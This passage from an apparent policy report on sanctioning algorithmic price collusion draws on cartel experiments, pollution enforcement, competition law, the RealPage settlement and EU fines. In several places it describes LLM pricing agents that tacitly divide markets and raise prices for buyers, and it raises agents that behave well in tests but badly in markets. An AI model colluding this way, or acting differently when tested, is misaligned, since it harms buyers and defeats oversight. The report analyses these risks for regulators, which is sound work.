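A program that maximises profit has no such desire for revenge, though it might learn to behave as if it did. More importantly, sellers can't use a monitor to retaliate against each other if it acts only on market data, but they could if it opened a case whenever one seller complained about another.

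Both experiments used fines that were too small to deter a seller who cared only about money. In Amsterdam, a fine at the top price was 3.67 points, slightly more than a round's profit. But with a 15 percent chance of detection, the average fine was only 0.55 points a round, while the gain from collusion was 3 points. In the larger experiment, the expected fine was 20 points a round and the gain was 80, so the authority would have had to catch cartels in 40 percent of rounds to make them unprofitable. Many participants gave up talking anyway, perhaps because they disliked the risk or felt that price-fixing was wrong. A Q-learning seller has neither motive, but an LLM agent might respond to a warning in a similar way, since its training text is full of people who obey the law. Garra's seven runs with a warning are too few to tell.

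Some sellers kept prices high even after they stopped talking. In Amsterdam, groups facing fines talked in 27 percent of rounds but charged more than the competitive price in 50 percent, so they kept prices up in many rounds without a fresh discussion. In the larger experiment, pairs that paid a fine and didn't form a new cartel still raised their prices gradually over the next few rounds. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that fines on explicit cartels may push sellers towards tacit collusion. Pricing software usually colludes tacitly from the start, so a penalty for communicating wouldn't affect it, and deterrence would have to come entirely from a penalty based on prices or market shares.

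Leniency did more against cartels than fines alone, mostly by destroying trust between members. In Amsterdam, at least one member undercut the agreed price in 97 percent of cartels, and no cartel lasted more than one round. In the larger experiment, 70 percent of sellers who undercut their partner reported the cartel at the same time. Leniency reduced the number of cartels in that experiment, but the surviving ones were stable and charged high prices, so the average price was about the same as with no enforcement. Only rewards for reporting brought prices close to the competitive level. With rewards, participants reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the round they formed, often after agreeing to a high price just to cheat the other seller and collect the money.

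These results may depend on the limits on communication, since participants could exchange only price ranges or minimum prices. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek point out that cartel experiments give very different results when participants can talk freely. LLM agents that exchange messages, like those in the auction that Agrawal and colleagues studied, would be closer to participants who can talk freely, and they are the only pricing agents that would have an agreement to report.

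Neither experiment tested escalation, because the penalty for a fifth conviction was no larger, as a share of revenue or in points, than the penalty for the first. The evidence on escalating penalties comes from pollution enforcement.

### Why polluters comply when fines are rare

Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, followed 251 large American pulp and paper mills for 14 years. State agencies fined mills only 39 times for exceeding the limits on the two main pollutants, and the median fine was $9,000. Yet in an average month only about 1 percent of mills broke a limit. Average discharges were 38 percent of the permitted level for one pollutant and 31 percent for the other.

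This looks like a puzzle for the Becker rule, under which a small and unlikely fine should deter hardly anyone. Economists often call it the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who is not the Harrington of the cartel pricing model. In 1988 he argued that a regulator can go easy on a first violation and still deter firms if a violation moves them into a group that faces more inspections and heavier fines. A firm then has to consider everything that could happen while it is in the strict group, as well as the fine for the violation itself. A regulator using this approach would collect few fines, because most firms would stay out of the strict group.

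*A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) reports that Norwegian inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, but that this leniency applied to minor violations. A firm tempted to commit a serious violation can't infer that it would go unpunished.

Either answer would be a reason not to copy only the mild part of the system. A market monitor that issues a warning and a small fine, without a credible threat of harsher penalties, would resemble the environmental agencies only superficially. Accidents also have different causes in the two settings. A mill's discharges vary with the weather and the health of the microbes that treat its waste water, so even a careful mill sometimes exceeds a limit, and it makes sense for the regulator to forgive that. Pricing software posts exactly the price it chooses, so the accidents in a market are mostly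 errors by the detector.

### A randomised trial of audits and letters

Agencies usually inspect the firms they suspect, which makes it hard to tell whether an inspection changed a firm's behaviour. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) avoided this problem with a randomised trial. In 2007, Norway's environmental agency began to enforce rules it had largely ignored on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. About 2,000 firms imported such goods from Asia. The agency chose at random which of them to audit and which to send a letter saying that it would audit more firms.

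Between 2008 and 2010 it carried out 534 audits. In 114 of them an official visited the firm, and in the other 420 the firm filled in the same form itself and posted it back.

| Comparison | Share of firms in violation |
|---|---|
| Not audited the year before | 41% |
| Audited the year before | 26% |
| No letter about more audits | 33% |
| Letter about more audits | 41% |
| Audit by a visiting official | 54% |
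| Audit by the firm itself | 30% |

Being audited reduced violations in the following year by 15 percentage points. A visit reduced them by 28 points and a self-audit by 12. The trial found no reduction from the letter. After Telle adjusts for how the agency drew its sample, firms that received the letter did 2 points worse, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. So the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

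Telle argues that firms expected a second chance because the agency normally sends a warning with a deadline first, so they could safely wait to comply until an inspector turned up. More frequent audits would then make little difference to firms that haven't had one, while an audit would make a large difference to the firm that gets it, which matches the data. In theory, a free first warning has the same weakness when detection is uncertain.

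Other explanations also fit. Some firms may not have read or believed the letter. The odds of an audit were still low, at 8 to 10 percent a year for the average firm. Firms also learn the rules from an audit, which could account for part of its effect in an area the agency had neglected for years. Since most audits were self-audits, part of the measured improvement could come from firms learning what to write on the form.

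The letter to importers was a general announcement, whereas a warning on a sanction ladder is closer to what Norwegian firms received after an audit had found something. The trial therefore gives some support to individual warnings backed by a deadline and a threat, but none to telling every seller that someone is watching. The written prohibition in the ladder experiment, which mentioned possible monitoring and had no visible effect, was more like the letter.

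The evidence on timing applies less well to algorithmic sellers. A Norwegian importer could expect to wait years for its first audit, whereas an automated monitor can check every seller in every round. If the detector is good, sellers who wait for a warning would get it sooner and profit less from waiting.

The agency in the trial assigned the type of audit at random, so the true violation rate should have been about the same in both groups, but firms auditing themselves found a rate 24 points lower. A monitor that relies on sellers to describe their own pricing software should expect a similar undercount. It would do better to collect logs automatically and check a random sample itself.

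### What other firms learn from a fine

A fine can also reduce violations at firms that didn't have to pay it. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 paper mills from 1988 to 1996. In the year after an agency fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two thirds, and the effect on the other mills was nearly as large as the effect on the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward think mills are unsure how tough their regulator is and treat each fine as evidence of its toughness.

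Their 2008 paper found that news of a fine also affected mills that were already well within the law. After a fine elsewhere in the state, average discharges fell by 6 percent for one pollutant and 8 percent for the other, with drops among both the cleanest and the dirtiest quarters of mills. Clean mills have reason to react because discharges are partly random. About half of the violations for one of the pollutants came from mills that normally discharged less than half of their limit, so a mill that wants to avoid a fine needs to stay well below the limit.

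Agencies don't issue fines at random, which leaves some doubt about cause and effect. A state might become stricter in several ways at once, and the fine might be only the most visible change. Shimshack and Ward compared each mill with its own usual level and found no comparable effect when they assigned the fines to mills at random. This makes a coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't separate the effect of the fine from the effects of other changes in the same state at the same time.

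An effect of this size would be very valuable to a market monitor, because one well-founded fine could discipline dozens of sellers. Whether it would occur depends on who or what is learning. The owners of pricing software read the news and could respond much as mill managers do. A Q-learning seller learns only from its own profits, so it learns nothing from a fine on a competitor in another market. An LLM agent could take account of such a fine immediately, but only if somebody includes it in the prompt. The ladder's notices provided some of this information by giving each firm its rival's current standing, but they covered only one market.

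Memory also limits the effect of fines. Shimshack and Ward cite earlier research which found that a fine's effect fades quickly after about 12 months. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested saw the last 100 rounds. If such an agent repriced every hour, a fine would drop out of its record in a little over four days, unless the agent wrote it down in its notes. For fines to have a lasting effect on software, a monitor would have to keep mentioning past fines in its notices.

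Sellers would have a reason to keep wide margins like those of the paper mills only if they were unsure which prices would trigger a fine.

### What a flat scheme would change

The most ambitious attempt to estimate the value of escalating penalties concerns the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts sort plants into three groups: those in compliance, regular violators, and "high priority violators" with serious or repeated violations. In an average quarter, officials inspect 8 percent of compliant plants, 23 percent of regular violators and 40 percent of high priority violators, and the average fine rises across the three groups from $40 to $610 to $8,050.

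One Texas refinery became a high priority violator in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. In 2012 it had a minor release of a kind it had had before the leak, and the regulator doubled the fine because of its high priority status. The refinery invested twice in pollution control and monitoring equipment, and returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what would happen if fines didn't escalate. No comparable group of plants faces flat fines, so they built a model of a plant's decision. Each quarter, a plant in violation can either pay for an investment that will probably bring it back into compliance, or stay in violation and accept the inspections, fines and violator status that follow. Using records of about 108,000 plants from 2007 to 2013, they inferred how expensive each option seemed to plants from when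 they invested. For nearly all plants, investing was as unwelcome as a fine of $218,000 to $450,000.

They then changed the fines in the model and simulated the plants' responses. If regular and high priority violators paid the same fine and total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. If the regulator instead raised the flat fine until pollution was no worse than before, total fines would rise by 519 percent. The table gives more detail from the working version of the paper by Blundell and colleagues, in which the estimates differ slightly.

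| Average per plant and quarter | Escalating fines, as now | Flat fines, same total | Flat fines, same pollution | Top fines doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that are high priority violators | 1.3% | 30.1% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Pollution damage | $1.51 million | $3.97 million | $1.51 million | $1.47 million |
| Fines, averaged over all plants | $300 | $300 | $1,900 | $350 |

Despite the 164 percent figure, the model implies that flat fines can deter if they are high enough, though a regulator who uses them will collect much more money from firms. Under the flat scheme with the same total fines, about a third of plants end up in violation, so the small total is spread across many violators, at roughly 900 dollars each per quarter. That is trivial next to the cost of an investment. Under the flat scheme that keeps pollution constant, the fine is about 35,000 dollars per violator, and it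 works as well as escalation does.

The EPA has good reasons to avoid that, since fines are legally and politically difficult for it to impose and it doesn't want to put plants out of business over small violations. An automated monitor has less reason to use fines sparingly, so escalation would lose much of its benefit. It might still protect innocent sellers, but this model doesn't include that effect.

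The size of the benefit also depends heavily on how much plants differ. The headline figures come from a version of the model in which investment or official scrutiny costs some plants much more than others. If all plants have the same costs, replacing escalating fines with flat fines that have the same total raises pollution damage by only 21 percent. Escalation is useful when the regulator can't tell firms apart, because low fines are enough for some firms and heavier fines can be kept for the rest. Automated sellers probably differ at least as much as power stations do, given how widely the degree of collusion varied between language models and prompts.

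There are further reasons for caution. Both flat schemes remove the burden of being labelled a high priority violator, which many plants dislike even apart from the fines. For the largest group of plants in the model, the label was as bad as a fine of 5,600 dollars a quarter. The model also assumes that plants know how the regulator behaves, and it keeps the inspection policy for each group fixed when the fines change.

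A label would have no effect on a pricing agent, though it might embarrass the owner. The bigger difference is that a pricing agent can return to the competitive price in the next round, while a polluting plant needs money and usually a quarter or two to fix a problem. Escalation gives the plant time to do so before the heavy fines begin. If a pricing agent hasn't returned to the competitive price soon after a warning, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason, although its owner may need a few days to change a prompt or replace a model.

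Blundell and colleagues also considered fines equal to the extra pollution damage a plant causes, the environmental counterpart of a fine that grows with a cartel's overcharge. Damage would fall by 13 percent, but average fines would rise from 300 dollars to almost 55,000. When they scaled these fines down until pollution matched the current level, total fines were still about five times as high as under escalation. Again, this is a drawback only if collecting money is a problem.

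### Whether to concentrate on repeat offenders

Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Using data on water pollution, they estimate that an additional sanction prevents ten times as many violations when the regulator aims it at plants that seldom break the rules.

Their argument is that a threat costs nothing until someone ignores it. Let $V$ be the number of violations a plant commits on average and $P$ the penalty it expects for each one, and suppose that imposing a penalty costs the regulator $c$ per dollar. If the regulator raises $P$ slightly, and each extra dollar prevents $r$ violations, then preventing one more violation costs

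$$c\left(\frac{V}{r} - P\right)$$

Suppose a frequent violator commits 0.2 violations a month and expects a penalty of 2,000 dollars for each, and raising that penalty by 1,000 dollars would prevent 0.02 violations a month. An infrequent violator commits 0.01 a month and expects a penalty of 1,000 dollars for each, and the same increase would prevent 0.005. The frequent violator responds four times as strongly. But with $c$ at 1, preventing one of its violations costs 8,000 dollars, compared with 1,000 for the infrequent violator, because the regulator has to impose the penalty much more often. In the real data, too, frequent violators responded more to penalties, but the cost of punishing them outweighed this larger response.

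Shimshack and Ward ask where to spend the next dollar in a system that already punishes frequent violators far more harshly, while Blundell and colleagues ask what would happen if that extra harshness disappeared. Their findings can both be right if escalation is useful but regulators already use it so heavily that more would add little. The air pollution model is consistent with this, since doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced damage by less than 3 percent.

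Applied to a market monitor, the 2018 argument would favour a serious threat against sellers with clean records, and so a real fine for the first offence. But the argument assumes that penalties are expensive to impose, which may not be true for software. It also assumes that the regulator knows about violations without error. That was roughly true for water pollution because plants reported their own discharges every month, but a detector's first flag is much less reliable. The case for leniency after a first flag therefore rests on the risk of error, about which the pollution studies provide little evidence.

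### Warning letters, reoffending and undetected cartels

The evidence on warnings without fines is mixed. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found no effect on American mills from formal orders and notices of noncompliance, which are more serious than an ordinary letter. In Norway, audits reduced violations substantially, even though they usually led to nothing worse than a warning. The Norwegian firms were new to enforcement and had to prove by a deadline that they had fixed the problem, whereas the American mills had dealt with regulators for years and knew exactly what their limits were. A warning probably works best when the firm learns something new from it or has to respond in a way the regulator will check.

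If a competition authority writes to a seller about its prices, the seller can't easily prove that they are now independent of its rival's, whereas an importer can prove that it has removed a hazardous toy from sale. The authority would therefore have to ask for something it can check, such as a change to the software or to the data the software receives.

Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence on reoffending because researchers can observe every cartel. In the experiments by Bigoni and colleagues, close to 40 percent of convicted cartels formed again immediately when the penalty was a fine without leniency. When one member had cheated and reported the other under leniency, the pair almost never formed another cartel. A fine alone left the partners' trust in each other largely intact. Pricing agents don't need trust, but fines may have a similar limitation for them. If the same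 two programs continue with the same prompts and data after a fine, whatever led them to high prices is still there.

Real cartels are much harder to count. Bigoni and colleagues cite an analysis by Sproul (1993) of American cases in which prices rose slightly after the firms were convicted, which does not suggest strong deterrence. But authorities see only the cartels they catch. Hinloopen and Soetevent cite an estimate that American authorities detect 13 to 17 percent of cartels in a given year, but that estimate is also based only on cartels that were discovered.

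Suppose 40 percent of convicted firms start a new cartel straight away, and the authority detects 15 percent of cartels a year. After five years it will have caught 56 percent of the new cartels, so the recorded reoffending rate will be 22 percent. If firms also learn from their first conviction how to hide better, and detection drops to 5 percent a year, the recorded rate will be only 9 percent, which the authority could easily mistake for successful deterrence. Likewise, a rise in convictions after a new policy may come from better detection or from more cartels. Economists have tried to separate the two using changes in the number of detected cartels and how long they lasted. Using this approach, Miller (2009) found that the American leniency policy probably reduced cartel formation, but the approach can't show what happened to prices.

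In automated markets, unlike with traditional cartels, the monitor can record every price whether or not it suspects collusion. It could copy the Norwegian design and choose at random which markets give sellers a warning at the first flag and which give them a fine. Comparing average prices between the two groups would show which approach is better for buyers, even if no one knows which sellers were colluding. Those prices would also reflect any caution among competing sellers, so the comparison would measure the policy's overall effect on prices, not just its effect on collusion. It would miss sellers who leave the market because of wrongful fines, unless the monitor tracks them separately.

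## What competition authorities can do now

A monitor that fined sellers on market data alone would need a legal basis, which usually doesn't exist for tacit collusion. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements between firms and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that still involves contact. The French and German competition authorities conclude in *Algorithms and Competition* that a violation requires some communication between companies. Two LLM agents that divide the two-product market by watching each other's output haven't communicated in that sense, so they aren't breaking the law, even though buyers can lose 889 a round.

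Firms can't escape liability by blaming their software. Prompers, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, quote Commission guidelines that treat an algorithm as under its firm's control, much like an employee. But this only determines who is liable if an agreement exists. They add that purely parallel conduct is lawful, and that authorities have always found it hard to distinguish from illegal signalling.

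Courts are more willing to see an agreement when competitors share a pricing service. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that used the same platform. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the court did so because the hotels fed the platform current non-public data on prices and occupancy, understood that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The ruling only lets the case proceed. In a criminal case, the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. The facts the court relied on may all be absent when each seller runs its own agent on public prices.

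### Stretching the law on dominance

Article 102 of the EU treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position and doesn't require an agreement. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, several firms can hold a dominant position together through tacit coordination alone. Four factors matter:

- The firms can easily arrive at the same idea of how to coordinate.
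- Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- Each expects to gain nothing by departing from it.
- Neither outside competitors nor powerful customers can upset it.

The guidelines mention algorithms under the first two. Software from an online platform or another third party may help even dissimilar firms coordinate, and AI may let firms observe each other in markets that would otherwise be opaque. According to a footnote, the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind, although the Commission acknowledges that enforcement has been rare. The guidelines neither ban shared pricing algorithms nor set a specific rule for them.

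The division in the two-product market would probably meet all four conditions. Each firm has an obvious product to keep, and each sees the other's output. Breaking the division is unprofitable for a patient firm if its rival then goes back to competing, and the Commission accepts that the prospect of renewed competition can be a deterrent. The market has no other sellers, and buyers take the price as given.

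The third condition could exclude other cases that hurt buyers just as much. An authority must show that cheating would be unprofitable, though not that anyone retaliated. Some of the agents that Tran and Yu trained charged high prices and ignored a rival's price cut. Cheating would therefore have been profitable, so on a strict reading those agents weren't coordinating.

Even if the four conditions hold, dominance itself is lawful, so the authority must still find an abuse. The guidelines cover only conduct that excludes competitors, and firms that divide a market need not exclude anyone, so the abuse would have to be an excessive price. Since the *United Brands* judgment of 1978, EU courts have asked whether a price is excessive compared with cost, and then whether it is unfair in itself or compared with other products. The division raises the price from 63.33 to 70, about 10.5 percent.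 Authorities have mostly brought such cases over much larger price gaps, as with medicines whose prices had risen several-fold, so I would not expect a fine here.

Marinova (2025), in *Collective Dominance Under Scrutiny*, objects that the draft guidelines borrowed their framework from merger control and do not address a problem specific to Article 102. In a merger case, an authority predicts whether coordination will become likely and can block the deal, whereas under Article 102 it punishes firms for something they have already done.

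### Other proposals

In 1962 the American lawyer Donald Turner raised an objection that applies to any ban on tacit collusion. He argued that a court couldn't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets a price, because no rational firm could obey. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms could simply charge less. Turner's objection is weaker for pricing software, because an owner can stop a pricing agent from seeing rivals' prices, or let it see them only in summary. Such limits lowered prices in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues.

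Joseph Harrington, whose cartel model appears above, proposed in 2018 a legal ban on pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as a rule that punishes a rival for cutting its price. An authority can run an algorithm in a test market and see how it responds, whereas it can't inspect a manager's mind. But punishment is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, because competing sellers also match part of a rival's price cut.

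Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, want firms to disclose their pricing prompts and to test different wordings in simulated markets before deployment. They also suggest safe harbours for sellers that decide independently. In their tests, two Gemini agents with an efficiency prompt split two products between them after two rounds, while agents told to dominate the market had only partly specialised by round five. They call the split collusion, but specialisation alone doesn't show collusion, and each test lasted only ten rounds. Disclosure would still be useful because an authority could rerun the agents with their actual prompts.

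Some authorities can already act without finding that anyone broke the law. In a UK market investigation, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose remedies when a feature of a market harms competition. Its predecessor used this power in 2014 against coordination among cement producers, ordering one to sell a plant and restricting the price announcement letters and sales data that helped them monitor each other. Germany gave its authority a similar power in 2023. The European Commission proposed a tool of its own and, according to Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business*, named the tendency of algorithms towards tacit collusion as a possible target. It never adopted the tool in that form.

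These powers fit tacit collusion better than any other existing law, but they are slow and apply only to future conduct. An authority can change how the market works, for example by ordering a seller to stop its agent from seeing rivals' prices. It can't fine sellers for what they earned before, so it couldn't impose the fines in the middle of a sanction ladder.

### What California and New York have banned

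The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term, including output. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt its recommendation.

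The definition isn't limited to confidential data, so two sellers that put each other's public prices into the same LLM might well be using a common pricing algorithm. But they would break the law only if they also conspired or coerced someone. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that the new law may therefore prohibit little that wasn't already illegal. An earlier version was stricter because it applied a "knows or should know" test to users, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

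The change to court procedure may matter more. A complaint now needs only facts that make an agreement plausible and doesn't have to rule out independent action. This makes it easier for plaintiffs to start a case over parallel pricing and obtain a seller's prompts and logs, though they must still prove an agreement to win. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes one of the first lawsuits, in which consumers accuse operators of more than 1,700 filling stations of sharing confidential data through a pricing tool and raising petrol prices by up to 22 cents a gallon.

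New York went further, but only for housing, by banning building owners from using such software to set rents. A federal judge has blocked the law for now. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found the software company RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts free speech. A state that banned certain pricing advice without requiring proof of conspiracy would face the same argument.

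### Warning letters

The CMA sends warning letters to firms it suspects of breaking competition law and asks them what they have done in response. It also sends milder advisory letters. Neither is a finding of guilt, so the CMA can send one long before it could prove a case. Under its penalty guidance, the CMA can treat carrying on after a letter as an aggravating factor if it later fines the firm. These letters are close to the first step of a sanction ladder.

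The threat of a fine works only if the conduct is illegal. An authority could write to a seller about tacit collusion and ask it to change its software, but it couldn't truthfully threaten a fine if the seller refused. Evidence from pollution enforcement suggests that warnings work when backed by a deadline and a credible penalty, so such a letter would probably achieve little. Mentioning a possible market investigation might make it more effective.

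### Conduct rules and a monitor: the RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In a 2022 ProPublica investigation, legal experts said RealPage's methods could result in cartel-like behaviour. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage confidential data and in return received recommendations based on their competitors' data. The parties settled in November 2025, with RealPage paying the federal government nothing and admitting no wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025).

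The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts both the data and the design of the software.

- The software can't use confidential data from other owners' buildings when it recommends a rent, apart from a narrow exception for buildings with little history of their own.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from leases still in force.
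- A limit on daily price changes must be the same for increases and decreases.
- Customers must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage can't reward them for accepting it.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by 18 months. RealPage pays for the monitor, who can inspect its code, interview its staff and obtain documents on how the models are trained. The company can object to the monitor's actions only by alleging malfeasance, and only within 20 days. If the department accuses RealPage of breaking the rules, it has to show only that the company more likely than not did so. It can also reopen the case within five years if it decides the settlement hasn't fully solved the problem.

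The RealPage settlement is the closest thing to graduated sanctions in current competition law. It starts with conduct rules, and a court can punish a breach as contempt or impose further measures. But RealPage agreed to the low standard of proof and the narrow right to object, and an authority couldn't have imposed all of these terms on a firm that insisted on a trial.

The settlement's data rules remove the feature that made RealPage's software most useful to a cartel. That is hard to reconcile with one critic's claim, in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025), that the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The critics have a stronger case on money, because the settlement does little to deter the next firm if that firm can expect to keep everything it earned before settling.

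Other plaintiffs have filled part of that gap. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The cases, against RealPage and about 50 landlords, began in late 2022 and early 2023. A group of states is still suing RealPage. A court refused the company's request to dismiss their case around the start of October, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). A judge has cancelled the District of Columbia's March 2027 trial date.

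The federal settlement has moved slowly. The government answered eight public comments on it in May 2026. In July, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against the landlord Willow Bridge still referred to the court's entry of the RealPage judgment as a future event. Some duties applied before the judgment's entry, because the deadlines in the RealPage text run from a preliminary order.

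These rules may not help much against independent agents, because public asking rents, discounts and vacancies remain available to everyone. A landlord could have its own LLM agent read every rival's listings each hour and respond to each price cut without doing anything the judgment restricts. The case is a good precedent for inspecting pricing software, but not for punishing tacit collusion.

### Fines

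The Commission's 2006 fining guidelines start from the firm's annual sales $S$ of the product in question. For a cartel that lasted $T$ years, the basic amount is

$$gST + eS$$

where $g$ is at most 30 percent and $e$, a charge for joining a cartel at all, is between 15 and 25 percent. The Commission can add up to 100 percent for each earlier infringement. The final fine can't exceed 10 percent of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

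Suppose the owners of the two firms had agreed on the market division, which would make it illegal. Each round, Firm 1 sells 60 units at 70, for sales of 4,200, and gains 356 from the division, or 8.5 percent of its sales. The table uses 20 percent for both $g$ and $e$, and a cartel duration of three years.

| As a share of one year's sales of product A | First offence | Second offence |
|---|---|---|
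| Gain from three years of division | 25% | 25% |
| Fine before the cap | 80% | 160% |
| Fine if A is a tenth of the firm's turnover | 80% | 100% |
| Fine if A is the firm's whole business | 10% | 10% |

For the diversified firm, the first fine is about three times the gain, so it deters collusion if the chance of being caught is above 32 percent. For the firm that sells only A, the cap makes the fine smaller than the gain. After about 14 months of collusion, such a firm would profit even if it were certain to be caught, unless buyers also sued for damages. The increase for repeat offenders makes no difference to this firm.

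A small seller on an online marketplace is more likely to resemble the second firm. The cap reasonably aims to protect firms from bankruptcy, but it stops fines from escalating in the cases where graduated sanctions would need them to.

Basing the fine on sales also encourages a cartel to raise its price, because it can reduce the fine by selling less at a higher price (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013). If firm 1 expects to lose 5 percent of its revenue to fines, the most profitable division price rises from 70 to about 71. A fine based on the overcharge would lower the price.

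Fines can still be large. Idowu and colleagues list 2.93 billion euros for a group of truck makers in 2016 and 329 million euros for Delivery Hero and Glovo in 2025. In the US, a company convicted of a cartel offence faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. All of these penalties require an agreement or a concerted practice.

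### Credit for a compliance programme

US sentencing guidelines set a company's base fine for a cartel at 20 percent of the sales affected. The court then applies a multiplier that depends on the company's culpability score. The score starts at 5, which gives a multiplier between 1 and 2. Prior offences add points, and an effective compliance programme takes off 3. With no other adjustments, that reduction lowers the multiplier to between 0.75 and 0.80.

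After three years, with no other adjustments, the programme would reduce firm 1's fine from 60–120 percent of a year's sales to 45–48 percent, even though the programme is assumed to have failed. This would weaken deterrence considerably, because the chance of being caught would have to rise from 21–42 percent to 53–56 percent to deter the division.

Courts almost never grant the reduction. The US Sentencing Commission counted 11 reductions among nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over three decades. Since 2019, federal antitrust prosecutors have also considered a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, which may be worth more to the company than a reduced fine.

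In the UK, the CMA's 2021 penalty guidance allows a discount of up to 10 percent for a firm that has taken adequate steps to comply. The European Commission doesn't reduce fines for compliance programmes. Prompers and colleagues write that neither authority does, but this is wrong for the CMA.

The Commission refuses to give compliance credit on the grounds that a programme that didn't prevent a cartel doesn't deserve a reward. Critics add that a firm can buy manuals and training sessions without changing its conduct, and that an authority can't easily tell whether it has changed. Supporters reply that without credit, firms invest too little in catching employees who break the law.

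The paperwork problem may be easier to solve for pricing software, because a firm can test its agent before using it and keep the results. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, has told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, and to document that review as it happens. An authority could repeat the firm's tests and give credit for the agent's measured behaviour, as the experimental ladder does, and none for the manual. The firm would lose the credit if its agent behaved well in a test but badly in the market.

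### Taking away the right to sell, manage or set prices

Governments can exclude colluding firms from public contracts. Under EU procurement law, a buyer may exclude a bidder for up to three years, without waiting for a conviction, if there are sufficiently plausible indications that the bidder agreed with others to distort competition. The bidder can regain eligibility by paying compensation, cooperating with investigators and changing its organisation. Development banks use similar powers. Idowu and colleagues describe how the World Bank barred one construction firm for two years over a project in Madagascar and another for four and a half years over a project in the Philippines.

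Courts can also ban people from running companies. After two Australian waste companies fixed prices, their former chief executives were banned from managing corporations for five years. In 2016, a director of a company that sold posters on Amazon became the first British director to be disqualified for breaking competition law. The company and a competitor had agreed not to undercut each other and had set their repricing software to carry this out. The advantage of disqualifying a person over suspending the seller is that buyers keep their supplier. Disqualification makes sense only if the person knew, or should have known, what the software was doing.

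The best example of suspending a company's freedom to set prices comes from electricity. US power companies need permission from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to sell at market-based rates. In November 2012 the commission suspended that permission for a JPMorgan subsidiary for six months, starting the following April, because the company had given misleading information during an inquiry into its bidding. The subsidiary could still supply power but had to accept the market's price. In July 2013 the commission settled its case over the bidding itself for $410 million.

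This kind of suspension avoids most of the harm of removing a seller. If firm 1 in the two-product market had to sell its competitive quantities of both products, and firm 2 chose its most profitable response, prices would return to 63.33.

Electricity regulators can suspend a company's permission to charge market prices because the law requires wholesale rates to be "just and reasonable", and companies must qualify for an exception to use market pricing. A shop or a hotel needs no permission to set its prices, so there is no licence for a competition authority to suspend. The authority would have to obtain an equivalent restriction through a court order or a settlement.

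### How these powers compare with an automated ladder

| Instrument | Speed | What the authority has to show | How the firm can challenge it | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK warning letter | No formal procedure | A reason for concern | By replying | Everything |
| RealPage settlement | 15 months from lawsuit to settlement | Nothing at first, because RealPage consented | Very narrowly, once the monitor starts work | A court can change the rules |
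| EU cartel fine | Usually several years | An agreement or concerted practice | Before a court that can change the amount | The fine, with interest |
| Suspension of market-based rates | About six months from formal notice to effect | A breach of the conditions for market pricing | By asking for a rehearing, then in court | The status, but not lost profits |
| Experimental ladder | About five rounds | Signals above a threshold | No appeal, only clean rounds | Warnings, but not fines already paid |

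The ladder's speed is valuable. If sellers repriced every hour, there would be about 11,000 rounds in 15 months, and the division would cost buyers 9.7 million. The ladder can act quickly only because it doesn't require anyone to prove an agreement or hear the seller's side.

A public authority couldn't copy that. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights treated an Italian competition fine as criminal in nature, and accepted it because judges could review the whole decision. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the securities regulator couldn't impose fines for fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury. Lawyers dispute how far that ruling extends, but an agency that let software impose fines for collusion would certainly face legal challenges based on it.

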